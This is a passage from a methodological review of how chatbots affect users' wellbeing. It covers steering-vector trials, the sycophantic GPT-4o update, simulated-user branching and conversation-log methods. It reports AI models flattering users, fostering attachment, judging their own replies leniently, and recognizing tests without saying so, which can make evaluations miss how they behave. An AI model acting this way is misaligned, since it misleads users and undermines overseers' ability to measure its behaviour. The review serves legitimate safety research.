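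Researchers testing an assistant could ask participants for permission to link their accounts to such records. Many would refuse, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't, but this would affect both trial groups equally if researchers asked before assigning anyone. A company would need strong safeguards before it combined conversations about suicide with medical files. An independent research group could link the data and give the company only totals.

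Records are also biased, because they contain only the events that reach a doctor or a coroner. Suppose 1% of users attempt suicide whether the assistant replies with validation or a referral. Half of these people get medical care after validation, compared with 65% after a referral, because the assistant encouraged them to seek it. The records would show attempts by 0.50% of users after validation and 0.65% after a referral, so the referral would appear to raise the rate by 30% when its only effect was to get more people treated. Deaths are much less prone to this error but are far too rare for most trials. Asking participants directly as well would help, since records and self-reports are likely to miss different people.

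### Long-term holdout groups

A company can also keep a random group of users on the old version of a product for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. Facebook's two-year comparison was one such *holdout*. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking whether a company's short-term measures can be trusted. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, most for two weeks or less, so they would have to choose which changes to follow for longer. A change to how an assistant responds to distress would be a good candidate.

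A holdout ensures that a comparison group still exists when late harms appear, but the company must also measure those harms. If it tracks only activity, it can't distinguish a user who has died from one who has lost interest. The holdout group must also receive urgent safety fixes, because it would be wrong to leave people with a version known to be dangerous to preserve the comparison.

Developers may update an assistant several times during a year, so the holdout ends up comparing the old version with several new ones. This comparison can show whether users are better off overall, but not which update was responsible. Starting a new holdout with each major update would help separate the updates' effects, but it would also divide users into smaller groups.

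Short experiments also include too large a share of heavy users, because people who don't open the product during the test can't take part. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users who write every day and 1,000 who write on one random day a month, perhaps when things are at their worst. A one-week test would include all of the first group and about 230 of the second, so daily users would make up 81% of the sample instead of half. A test that ran for several months would include nearly everyone.

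## What trials with chatbot users have found about later effects

The main randomized trials of how chatbots affect loneliness, attachment and wellbeing have lasted three to six weeks and kept most of their participants. Researchers have followed people for longer without randomizing them, but *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of users of the companion service Character.AI, lost 63% of its participants in about a year.

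### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied how people are affected by talking every day to a chatbot that tries to build a relationship with them. Such a chatbot jokes, simulates emotions, claims to have lived experiences and gradually discloses more about itself.

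They controlled this trait with a *steering vector*. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Researchers can change the model's behavior by adding another list of numbers to the activations at one layer:

$$
h' = h + \lambda v .
$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B (a model with downloadable weights), $v$ is the steering vector, and $\lambda$ is the dose. Kirk and colleagues found $v$ using about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted $v$ until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more probable. In the trial, $\lambda$ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and each participant kept the same value throughout.

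A steering vector is harder for users to override than a prompt. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the model, halfway through a conversation, to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. Prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25, but at doses of ±1.5, stronger than those in the trial. The unsteered model shifted about as easily as the prompted ones, so the main analysis excludes it ($\lambda = 0$) and compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

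The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at $\lambda = -1.5$ to 88.6% at $\lambda = 1.5$. Participants with a relationship-seeking chatbot therefore also had a more flattering one, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two traits.

The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. They talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomized whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the last session, and dropout did not differ between the groups. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% returned for a survey about a month later.

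At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking chatbots and warmed to the others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings developers use for training overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behavior in the long run. That seems right, but the relationship-seeking chatbots were still ahead after a month, so a company that measured only engagement would have chosen them at either point.

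The other outcomes give less reason to choose them. These are the differences Kirk and colleagues found, with the first three averaged over daily ratings and the next two over weekly ones:

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable (0–100) | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
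| Feeling understood by the AI (0–100) | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI (0–100) | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health after a month (standard deviations) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.06 |

Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although people clearly noticed it.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a dose of $\lambda = 0.5$ and were lower at $\lambda = 1$, perhaps because an openly emotional machine puts people off. Comparing only the two extremes would have missed this peak. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, closer to the peak than to either end of the range.

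### Attachment without a benefit

Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a measure of separation distress. Ratings were 6 points higher in the relationship-seeking groups. They also rose over the month in every group, but mostly in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good, so the rise is weak evidence that attachment keeps growing with use. The 6-point gap is more reliable because all the groups faced the same ending.

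Kirk and colleagues also measured behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to stay longer, unpaid, to say goodbye to their AI. About 44% accepted. On average, people with relationship-seeking chatbots were no more likely to accept than those with relationship-avoiding ones, because many people with the coldest chatbot also said goodbye. This test therefore gives less support than the questionnaires do to the idea that warmth creates attachment.

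Kirk and colleagues fitted trend lines to how much each person liked the chatbot and how sad they were to stop. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, which they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 exposed to relationship-seeking, and for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional. The classification uses only the direction of each line, and the sadness line uses data from at most four Fridays, including the last. Someone can also fit the pattern without being worse off.

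The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the effect on loneliness and social connection was also close to zero. These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average effect, but not serious harm to a few people. If 1% of participants had lost half a standard deviation, the average would have fallen by only 0.005 standard deviations. Everyone in the comparison talked to an AI, so the result doesn't show how a month with a chatbot affects wellbeing compared with a month without one.

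People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy (−0.11 to −0.01). This small effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. It runs against the common assumption that talking through one's feelings with a chatbot helps at least a little.

To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the people who had only one session. Those who discussed emotions for a month were no worse off than the single-session participants, but those who discussed policy were 0.09 standard deviations better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional conversations took the place of something more beneficial. This is possible, but they did not randomize people between the two studies, so differences between the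 two sets of volunteers could also explain the result. It also isn't obvious why debating policy with a chatbot would improve anyone's emotional health.

### How the trial protected its participants

The UK AI Security Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute each approved the study, and all participants gave informed consent. Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only to report technical problems. Each week they received educational material related to their topic, and at the end the researchers explained the purpose of the study and gave them resources on relationships with AI. In the final survey, 93% said they had enjoyed taking part.

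Future trials could easily copy the button, but it works only when participants recognize that something is wrong. Someone upset by a reply may press it, but someone who is becoming attached to a chatbot and enjoying it probably won't, so the absence of reports is little reassurance about the harm this trial was designed to detect. The farewell also carried a small risk, since 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt more negative toward it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses. A trial with users in acute distress would need people who watch for danger without waiting for a report, as CAMPUS had.

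### What the MIT and OpenAI trial randomized

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The study had nine conditions, which combined three kinds of interaction (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended). One personal prompt was a request for help reflecting on what the participant was grateful for, and one non-personal prompt was a suggestion to discuss remote work. The outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use of it.

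Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions on these outcomes. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial could compare voices and topics but could not test whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

In a much-discussed result of the trial, participants who chose to talk for longer than five minutes reported more loneliness, less contact with other people and more dependence. The associations were small, as Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Because the trial did not randomize this extra time, long conversations may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have wanted longer conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint statement with MIT, says that the correlations with usage do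 not establish a cause.

Some of the statement's other findings are easier to misread because they combine a randomized condition with self-chosen use. Voice was associated with better wellbeing when people used it briefly and worse wellbeing when they used it for long periods each day. The computer assigned the voice, but participants decided how long to use it. If an engaging voice kept lonely people talking while others stopped, heavy users in the voice groups would differ from heavy users in the text group. The same problem arises when researchers compare only the users whom a classifier flags after each first reply. To learn what longer use does, researchers would have to randomize the number of minutes. Kirk and colleagues could have tested the effect of the number of sessions in this way by randomly assigning participants to either one session or a month of them.

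Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that the trial's topics did affect whether the same 981 people would choose an AI, a human or both for discussing personal matters.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
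| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

A month of personal conversations seems to have made people more willing to confide in an AI and less willing to confide in a person. One reason for caution is that the personal group was already 11 points more willing to choose AI before the trial began, a larger gap than chance usually produces in groups of about 330. The effect remained clear after Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial answer. But they measured only stated preferences and didn't check whether anybody stopped confiding in friends.

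### Trials against word games and a waiting list

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle instead, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Of these, 155 finished the trial. The groups showed no significant differences in loneliness, social health or perceived effects on their relationships.

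With about 78 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, so it would almost certainly have missed an effect the size of the one Kirk and colleagues found for emotional topics. One difference did appear after one and two weeks, when chatbot users scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of desire for social connection, but it was gone by the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a desire to connect with other people. But the scale measured agreement with statements such as "I want or need company right now", which could equally express loneliness or a wish to return to the chatbot.

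The trial also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their social lives, usually a good one. It didn't randomize how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so general enthusiasm for Replika could explain both answers. People who rated it as more humanlike did not score higher on the separate scale of social health.

Four weeks after the trial, 133 people answered another survey. Only 22% of the chatbot group had continued using Replika at all, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. Three weeks with a companion chatbot did not create a lasting habit for most people. Six of the 65 chatbot users who answered were still using it, and a much larger trial would be needed to tell whether it was good for them. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations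 and 60 used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

The most favorable results come from a six-week trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app built around a chatbot called Sunnie that ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app at least twice a week or to wait for access. After six weeks, app users reported more positive emotions than the waiting group, by 0.33 standard deviations. Loneliness, belonging, resilience and several other measures also changed slightly more favorably among app users, but negative emotions, depression, anxiety and stress showed no such difference.

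These gains are less certain than they look. Cachia and colleagues tested eight main outcomes. Six passed the usual 5% threshold, with $p$-values between 0.02 and 0.05, but none would pass a standard correction for testing eight outcomes at once. The students also knew whether they had the app, and those who had it may have felt better because somebody had offered them help. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge this limit of a waiting-list comparison.

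Two of the six authors work for Flourish Science, the company behind the app, and sit on its board. A third advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declare no conflicts. The team preregistered its hypotheses and published its data, which makes the work easier for outsiders to check, but an independent trial with an active comparison would be more convincing.

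Even then, the result would measure the effect of the whole app, which gave students breathing exercises, badges, reminders and weekly reports as well as the chatbot. Flourish also scanned conversations for signs of danger, asked about the user's safety when it detected any, and could show crisis contacts and alert human reviewers. Any benefit might have come mostly from the exercises, with the conversations adding nothing.

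### Why OpenAI's tests did not stop the GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran a randomized comparison with users before it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The company's later account helps explain why the comparison was not enough.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings as one of its measures. A model trained to win approval will do well in a test of approval, so the test was least able to detect the fault that the training had encouraged.

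OpenAI's standard pre-release evaluations did not track sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance but did not yet use the results in its release decisions.

The test's short length does not fully explain why it missed the problem. Within two days of the update reaching everyone, OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt on the Sunday night, before withdrawing the update. A direct measure of flattery might therefore have caught the problem within the original test. Longer tests are necessary for harms that don't show in the replies themselves, such as users gradually withdrawing from their friends.

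OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good, to test for sycophancy, and to let some users try new models early. It also promised better A/B tests but did not say whether they would follow people for longer. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so the company had more than enough for a long-term holdout group.

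### Which replies made the difference

All of these trials kept each person in one condition throughout, as an A/B test does, so they can't show which replies caused the effects. Warmth might create attachment mainly in the first few conversations, or only when someone has just disclosed something painful. In either case, a developer could reduce warmth only at those points instead of making the whole assistant colder.

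Shi and colleagues used language models to look for 13 behaviors in the conversations from the MIT and OpenAI trial. Users whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to prefer AI for personal matters afterwards, and the odds nearly doubled for each standard deviation of additional validation. Inquiries into personal information had no detectable link to later preference.

What users disclosed may explain why validation, but not asking, was associated with a shift toward AI. ChatGPT validates feelings when users express them, and people who bring their troubles to a chatbot may already be coming to prefer it. Users who shared more problems showed almost the same increase in odds. Shi and colleagues adjusted for assigned topic and initial preference, but people still differed in what they chose to disclose within a topic. Only randomizing the replies to similar disclosures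 would separate the effect of validation from the effect of having feelings to validate.

Researchers could use the steering vector that Kirk and colleagues built for such a trial. Software could draw a new value of $\lambda$ before each reply, with no change to the prompt. The vector's training examples already include conversations that branch at each of the model's turns and continue from both warm and cold replies, so that the vector works whatever came before. Researchers could then estimate how a warmer reply at one moment affects the user's next message and their separation distress at the end of the week. They would have to keep the values of $\lambda$ close together, perhaps 0 and 0.5. A chatbot that swung between −1 and 1 would seem erratic, and a cold reply to somebody who has just confided in it might not be in equipoise with a warm one.

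## Branched conversations with simulated users

If a language model plays the distressed person, researchers can compare replies that would be wrong to try on a real person. They let the simulated user and the assistant talk up to a chosen point, then copy the conversation. In each copy, or *branch*, the assistant gives a different reply and the two models continue talking. The researchers then score what follows in each branch and compare the scores.

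In the conversation with the student who dreads her exam, one branch might reply to her third message with a direct question about suicide and another with more validation. The two branches are identical up to that reply, which is impossible with a real student. Every decision point is also eligible in branching, so a branch can even withhold emergency help after she says she has the pills in front of her.

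Language models choose their words partly at random, so one reply can lead to many continuations. Suppose the simulated student agrees to call a friend in 30 of 50 continuations after the question and in 20 of 50 after validation. The estimated effect at that point is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10. Running more continuations would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the question works in other conversations. With $n$ conversations and $K$ continuations of each branch, the variance of the average effect is

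$$
\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{nK},
$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effect between conversations and $\sigma^2$ is the random variation between continuations. Only more conversations can reduce the first term. For a fixed number of continuations, it is therefore best to run one per branch in as many conversations as possible, unless the openings are expensive to generate. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves computation by reusing openings and branching only at the turns that matter most for what the agent does next.

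Researchers must also decide whether the user's later messages may change. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) keeps them the same. It replaces one earlier assistant message with a neutral placeholder, then replays the recorded user messages while the model writes new replies. This measures how an assistant's own words directly influence its later replies, but not how they influence those replies by changing what the user says. The recorded messages may also stop making sense, for example if the user thanks the assistant for advice that was removed.

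### Replacing one reply in 482 conversations

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used branching to study conversations about mental health. Their system, SIM-VAIL, creates 30 simulated users by pairing each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six aims, such as getting a distorted belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The chatbots included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all older than the leading models of late 2026. An automated judge scored how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10.

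Average concern scores rose over the turns, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some got worse gradually, some got worse early and stayed bad, and others recovered. The simulated users had instructions to plan messages likely to produce a safety failure, so the rise doesn't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. But psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims got much safer replies, so the aims alone don't explain the high scores.

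For the branching experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 and was followed by at least one more turn. They found 518 suitable conversations and report results for 482. One branch kept the concerning reply, and the other used a safer rewrite by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both branches continued with newly generated messages from the simulated user and the original chatbot.

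The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the rewrite. Over the next five turns, concern averaged 0.41 points lower than in the unchanged branch, with no clear sign that the effect was fading. The unchanged branch is essential because a very bad score is partly bad luck, so the replies after it would probably have scored better even without the rewrite.

An effect of 0.41 on a ten-point scale is small, and most of the concerning behavior probably remained. The simulated user still had instructions to provoke a failure, whereas a real user might have accepted the safer reply or left. In a second experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues instead rewrote the user message just before the concerning reply so that it put less pressure on the chatbot. This also made the reply safer, and the statistical evidence was much stronger ($t = -38$, compared with $-9$ for the first reply after a rewritten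 chatbot message). The chatbots' behavior evidently depended heavily on what the user had just written.

Both experiments measured only the chatbot's text, so they don't show whether the safer reply would have helped a person, and simulated users can't be followed up later to find out. The results do suggest a safeguard, proposed by Weilnhammer and colleagues, in which software would check each reply and rewrite risky ones before the user sees them. In a real product, most flagged replies might be harmless, as in the earlier example of a classifier for rare distress, so researchers should also test how rewriting affects harmless replies.

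### How good is the judge?

To check the automated judge, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges. The judge's scores correlated with a doctor's at $r = 0.49$, while two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at $r = 0.41$. The judge therefore predicted a doctor's rating at least as well as another doctor's rating did, but the doctors disagreed so much that this is an easy standard to meet.

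The judge may predict the doctors' average opinion better than it predicts a single doctor's rating. If each rating is a shared opinion plus independent error, a correlation of 0.41 between doctors means that one doctor's rating correlates with the shared opinion at $\sqrt{0.41} \approx 0.64$. The judge's correlation of 0.49 with a single doctor's rating would then imply a correlation of about $0.49 / 0.64 \approx 0.77$ with the shared opinion. However, that shared opinion could be wrong about which replies do harm. Only ten doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team did rate 270 whole conversations and agreed well with the judge.

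Judging errors that favor one branch are more serious than random errors, which matter little when researchers average over hundreds of branches. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models scored their own replies as 0.9 points less concerning than other models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both wrote the safer replies and scored the later turns. If the chatbots then imitated the style of those replies, the judge may have favored them for sounding like itself. Researchers could test this by having another company's model score the same branches.

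### Testing rules for a whole conversation

Two other experiments from 2026 compared rules that apply throughout a conversation, as a trial of assistant strategies would. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive timing for interventions meant to keep a simulated person from falling out of character, as they tend to do. Language models played students with ADHD who told a simulated friend about their school day over 28 messages. With no intervention, average symptom scores fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale that goes up to 54.

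The 1,200 conversations were divided equally among six conditions. In four of them, the software reminded the model of its role, using either the full description of the student or two general sentences. The reminders came either after messages 8, 16 and 24 (fixed timing) or whenever the symptom score had moved at least about 4.3 points from its starting level (adaptive timing). In the fifth condition, a separate model wrote new instructions about the symptoms that the student was showing too little or too much. The sixth had no intervention.

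| Timing | What the model received | Median number of interventions | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Full description | 3 | 35% |
| Fixed | General reminder | 3 | 22% |
| Adaptive | Full description | 4 | 38% |
| Adaptive | General reminder | 5 | 27% |
| Adaptive | Instructions on particular symptoms | 3 | 87% |

Adaptive timing had no clear advantage over fixed timing, even though it led to more interventions with the same content. Leins and colleagues suggest that an adaptive rule has to wait for enough drift to trigger it, while a fixed schedule can act sooner. The 87% figure may overstate how much more realistic the student became, because the instructions drew on the same symptom ratings that the researchers used to measure success and so gave the model direct guidance on how to score well.

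These results matter for branching because a simulated depressed person may seem to recover whatever the assistant writes. In a before-and-after comparison, that recovery would look like the assistant's effect. Comparing two branches removes any drift they share, but by the tenth turn there may be little depression left for a good reply to relieve. The results don't show when an assistant should step in to help a user.

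Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, tested a rule for the assistant to follow. They built simulated users from the Reddit histories of people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. A model imitated each person's style from five old posts and talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two small open-weight models. A classifier gave the simulated user's language a DelusionScore from 0 to 1, which was higher the more it resembled posts from those forums rather than posts from forums on subjects such as cooking.

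The score rose by about 0.02 per turn with all three assistants. It fell slightly for simulated users based on people from unrelated forums. When the software gave the assistant the user's current score before each reply, the score fell by about 0.02 per turn instead of rising. The assistants became more cautious and stopped elaborating on the user's beliefs.

The score served as a tailoring variable, but the experiment had no group in which the assistant received a constant warning to be careful, so the improvement may not have depended on the current score. Researchers could test this by adding that group and another in which the assistant receives scores from a different, randomly chosen conversation.

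The DelusionScore also partly reflects the topic of conversation, as Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge, so an assistant could lower it by changing the subject without changing what anyone believes. The assistants also may not have caused all of the original rise, because a model imitating someone's delusional posts may elaborate on its own earlier messages regardless of the replies it gets. Real transcripts can show whether the score also rises with people, but nobody randomized the replies in them.

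### Is it the same person in both branches?

The main attraction of branching is that the same simulated user receives both replies. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this may not be true, even when the simulated users start out identical. A short description, such as "a 30-year-old man", leaves out most details about the person, so the model fills them in as it writes and may base them on what the assistant says. If a health coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may make the man a serious athlete, whereas it may make him less active if the coach speaks more generally.

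Let $L$ be the description, $A$ the assistant's reply, and $X$ everything about the person that the description leaves open. The average outcome in a branch with reply $a$ is

$$
E[Y \mid A=a, L] = \int E[Y \mid A=a, X=x, L]\; P(x \mid A=a, L)\, dx .
$$

In a randomized trial, the last factor would be $P(x \mid L)$, because a reply can't change who the participant already was. In a simulation, this factor can differ between branches, and that difference confounds the comparison.

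Suppose the description of the student doesn't mention close friends. The simulation gives her close friends in 70% of continuations after a direct question, but in only 40% after validation. Whatever the assistant writes, she ends the conversation calm 80% of the time if she has close friends and 40% of the time if she doesn't. She is therefore calm in 68% of continuations after the question and 56% after validation. The question seems to raise her chance of ending calm by 12 percentage points, although it has no effect on her.

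Lin and colleagues detect such changes by asking the simulated users about things the assistant couldn't have altered, such as their race or political party. They ask in separate copies of each branch so that the questions don't affect the outcome. The answers differed between branches for models from several developers, both in opinion surveys and in conversations about books and films. Adding details to the description before the conversation often reduced the differences. Details closely related to the topic worked best, while general details such as region and income sometimes increased the differences.

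A long shared history probably helps too, because it establishes more about the person. But the student's three messages leave many details unspecified, and SIM-VAIL's profiles describe symptoms and aims, with little about family, work or friends. Researchers who branch such conversations should at least ask the simulated user in each branch whether she has people she can turn to and how long she has felt this way.

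### Do simulated users react like real ones?

A simulated user with a consistent persona may still react to a reply differently from a real user. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested this with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang picked points where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs and had several models write the user's next message from the same history. Huang then compared how often real and simulated users disputed the assistant's reply.

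| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |

The last column matters most for branching, because a simulator that always pushes back too much can still get the difference between two replies right. After a challenge, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back about twice as often as real users, but it did react. A researcher who used GPT-6 Luna would conclude that challenging users makes no difference to how much they argue. Luna mainly disputed statements that were factually wrong, and sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. Showing it examples of real users' reactions did not fix this.

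The Claude results come from only about 200 conversations. The difference among real users may partly reflect other causes, because nobody randomized whether ChatGPT challenged them and the table leaves out people who stopped replying. Real users left somewhat more often after a challenge, while simulated users rarely leave, so branching could miss the harm of a reply that drives people away.

Simulated users may write realistic messages and still not react to an assistant as real users would. The doctors who checked SIM-VAIL rated 80% of the simulated user messages as broadly plausible or genuine. But *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found only a weak relationship between how realistic simulated responses are and how accurately they reproduce the effects of a treatment. Making responses more realistic sometimes made the estimated effects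 less accurate.

Conversations can diverge further as they go on. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four versions of an assistant, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each person. The simulated users put the four versions in the same overall order as the real users did, but they picked the same favorite as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Real users' favorites were the same in their ratings and their rankings 69% of the time.

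The simulated users were also much more flattering and agreeable than real users. When real users became more sycophantic, the assistant tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, but with simulated users it tended to become less sycophantic. Mutual flattery could therefore escalate in conversations with people and never do so in a simulation. The simulated users were also far more alike than real people, especially when they discussed their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o is an old model and newer simulators may do better, but researchers can't assume they will.

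*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. The simulators were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, which made the customer-service agent look more successful than it was with people.

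In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that simulated users made an agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. Their study included people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A reply that works well in simulated branches may therefore work less well for some groups of real users.

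Researchers could test a simulator on a harmless question before relying on it for a dangerous one. Huang suggests randomizing whether an assistant challenges or endorses a view, with both real participants and simulated users. If the simulator reproduced the effect found in people, researchers would have more reason to trust it in similar conversations, but it could still fail to react as a suicidal person would.

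### When the assistant recognizes a test

The assistant may also behave differently because it recognizes that the user isn't real. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that no chatbot in SIM-VAIL remarked on this, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

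SIM-VAIL runs on Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests in which models rated Petri audits as less realistic than matched real conversations 95% of the time. An assistant that suspects it is being tested may behave well in both branches, which would hide a difference that real users would experience. If one reply makes the conversation seem more artificial than the other does, the comparison could be wrong in either direction.

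Critiquing and revising the simulated side of the conversation before each turn makes the test harder to spot. In audits of Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of comparisons in which the audit seemed more realistic than a real conversation from 10% to 26%, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts from a real session, simulates only what comes next, and checks whether the continuation seems less realistic than the session itself.

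Researchers who only want to know how the assistant replies don't have to simulate the user. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that complete simulated conversations differed from human ones. The researchers instead took real conversations, rewrote one of the participant's messages, and compared the assistant's next reply with and without the change. In the student's conversation, this method could show whether an assistant still offers help when she hints at suicide less directly, but not how she would respond to the offer.

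## Using conversation logs when nothing can be randomized

AI companies store many real conversations, which researchers can study without exposing anyone to a new risk. Two methods try to estimate causal effects from these logs. *Target trial emulation* imitates a randomized trial by carefully choosing whom to compare and when to start the comparison. *Off-policy evaluation* reweights logged conversations to estimate how a strategy that was never deployed would have performed.

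### Imitating a trial in existing data

Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, divide target trial emulation into two steps. Researchers first write the protocol of the trial they would ideally run, including who is eligible, which strategies it compares, when follow-up starts, and what outcome it measures. They then look for people in existing data who fit each part of the protocol, and adjust for differences between the treatment groups.

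The protocol requires researchers to choose a *time zero*, the moment when a person becomes eligible, starts a strategy and enters follow-up. These events happen together in a trial, but in existing data they can easily happen at different times. Hansford and colleagues cite a review of 200 observational drug studies in which this mismatch caused an avoidable bias in more than 75%.

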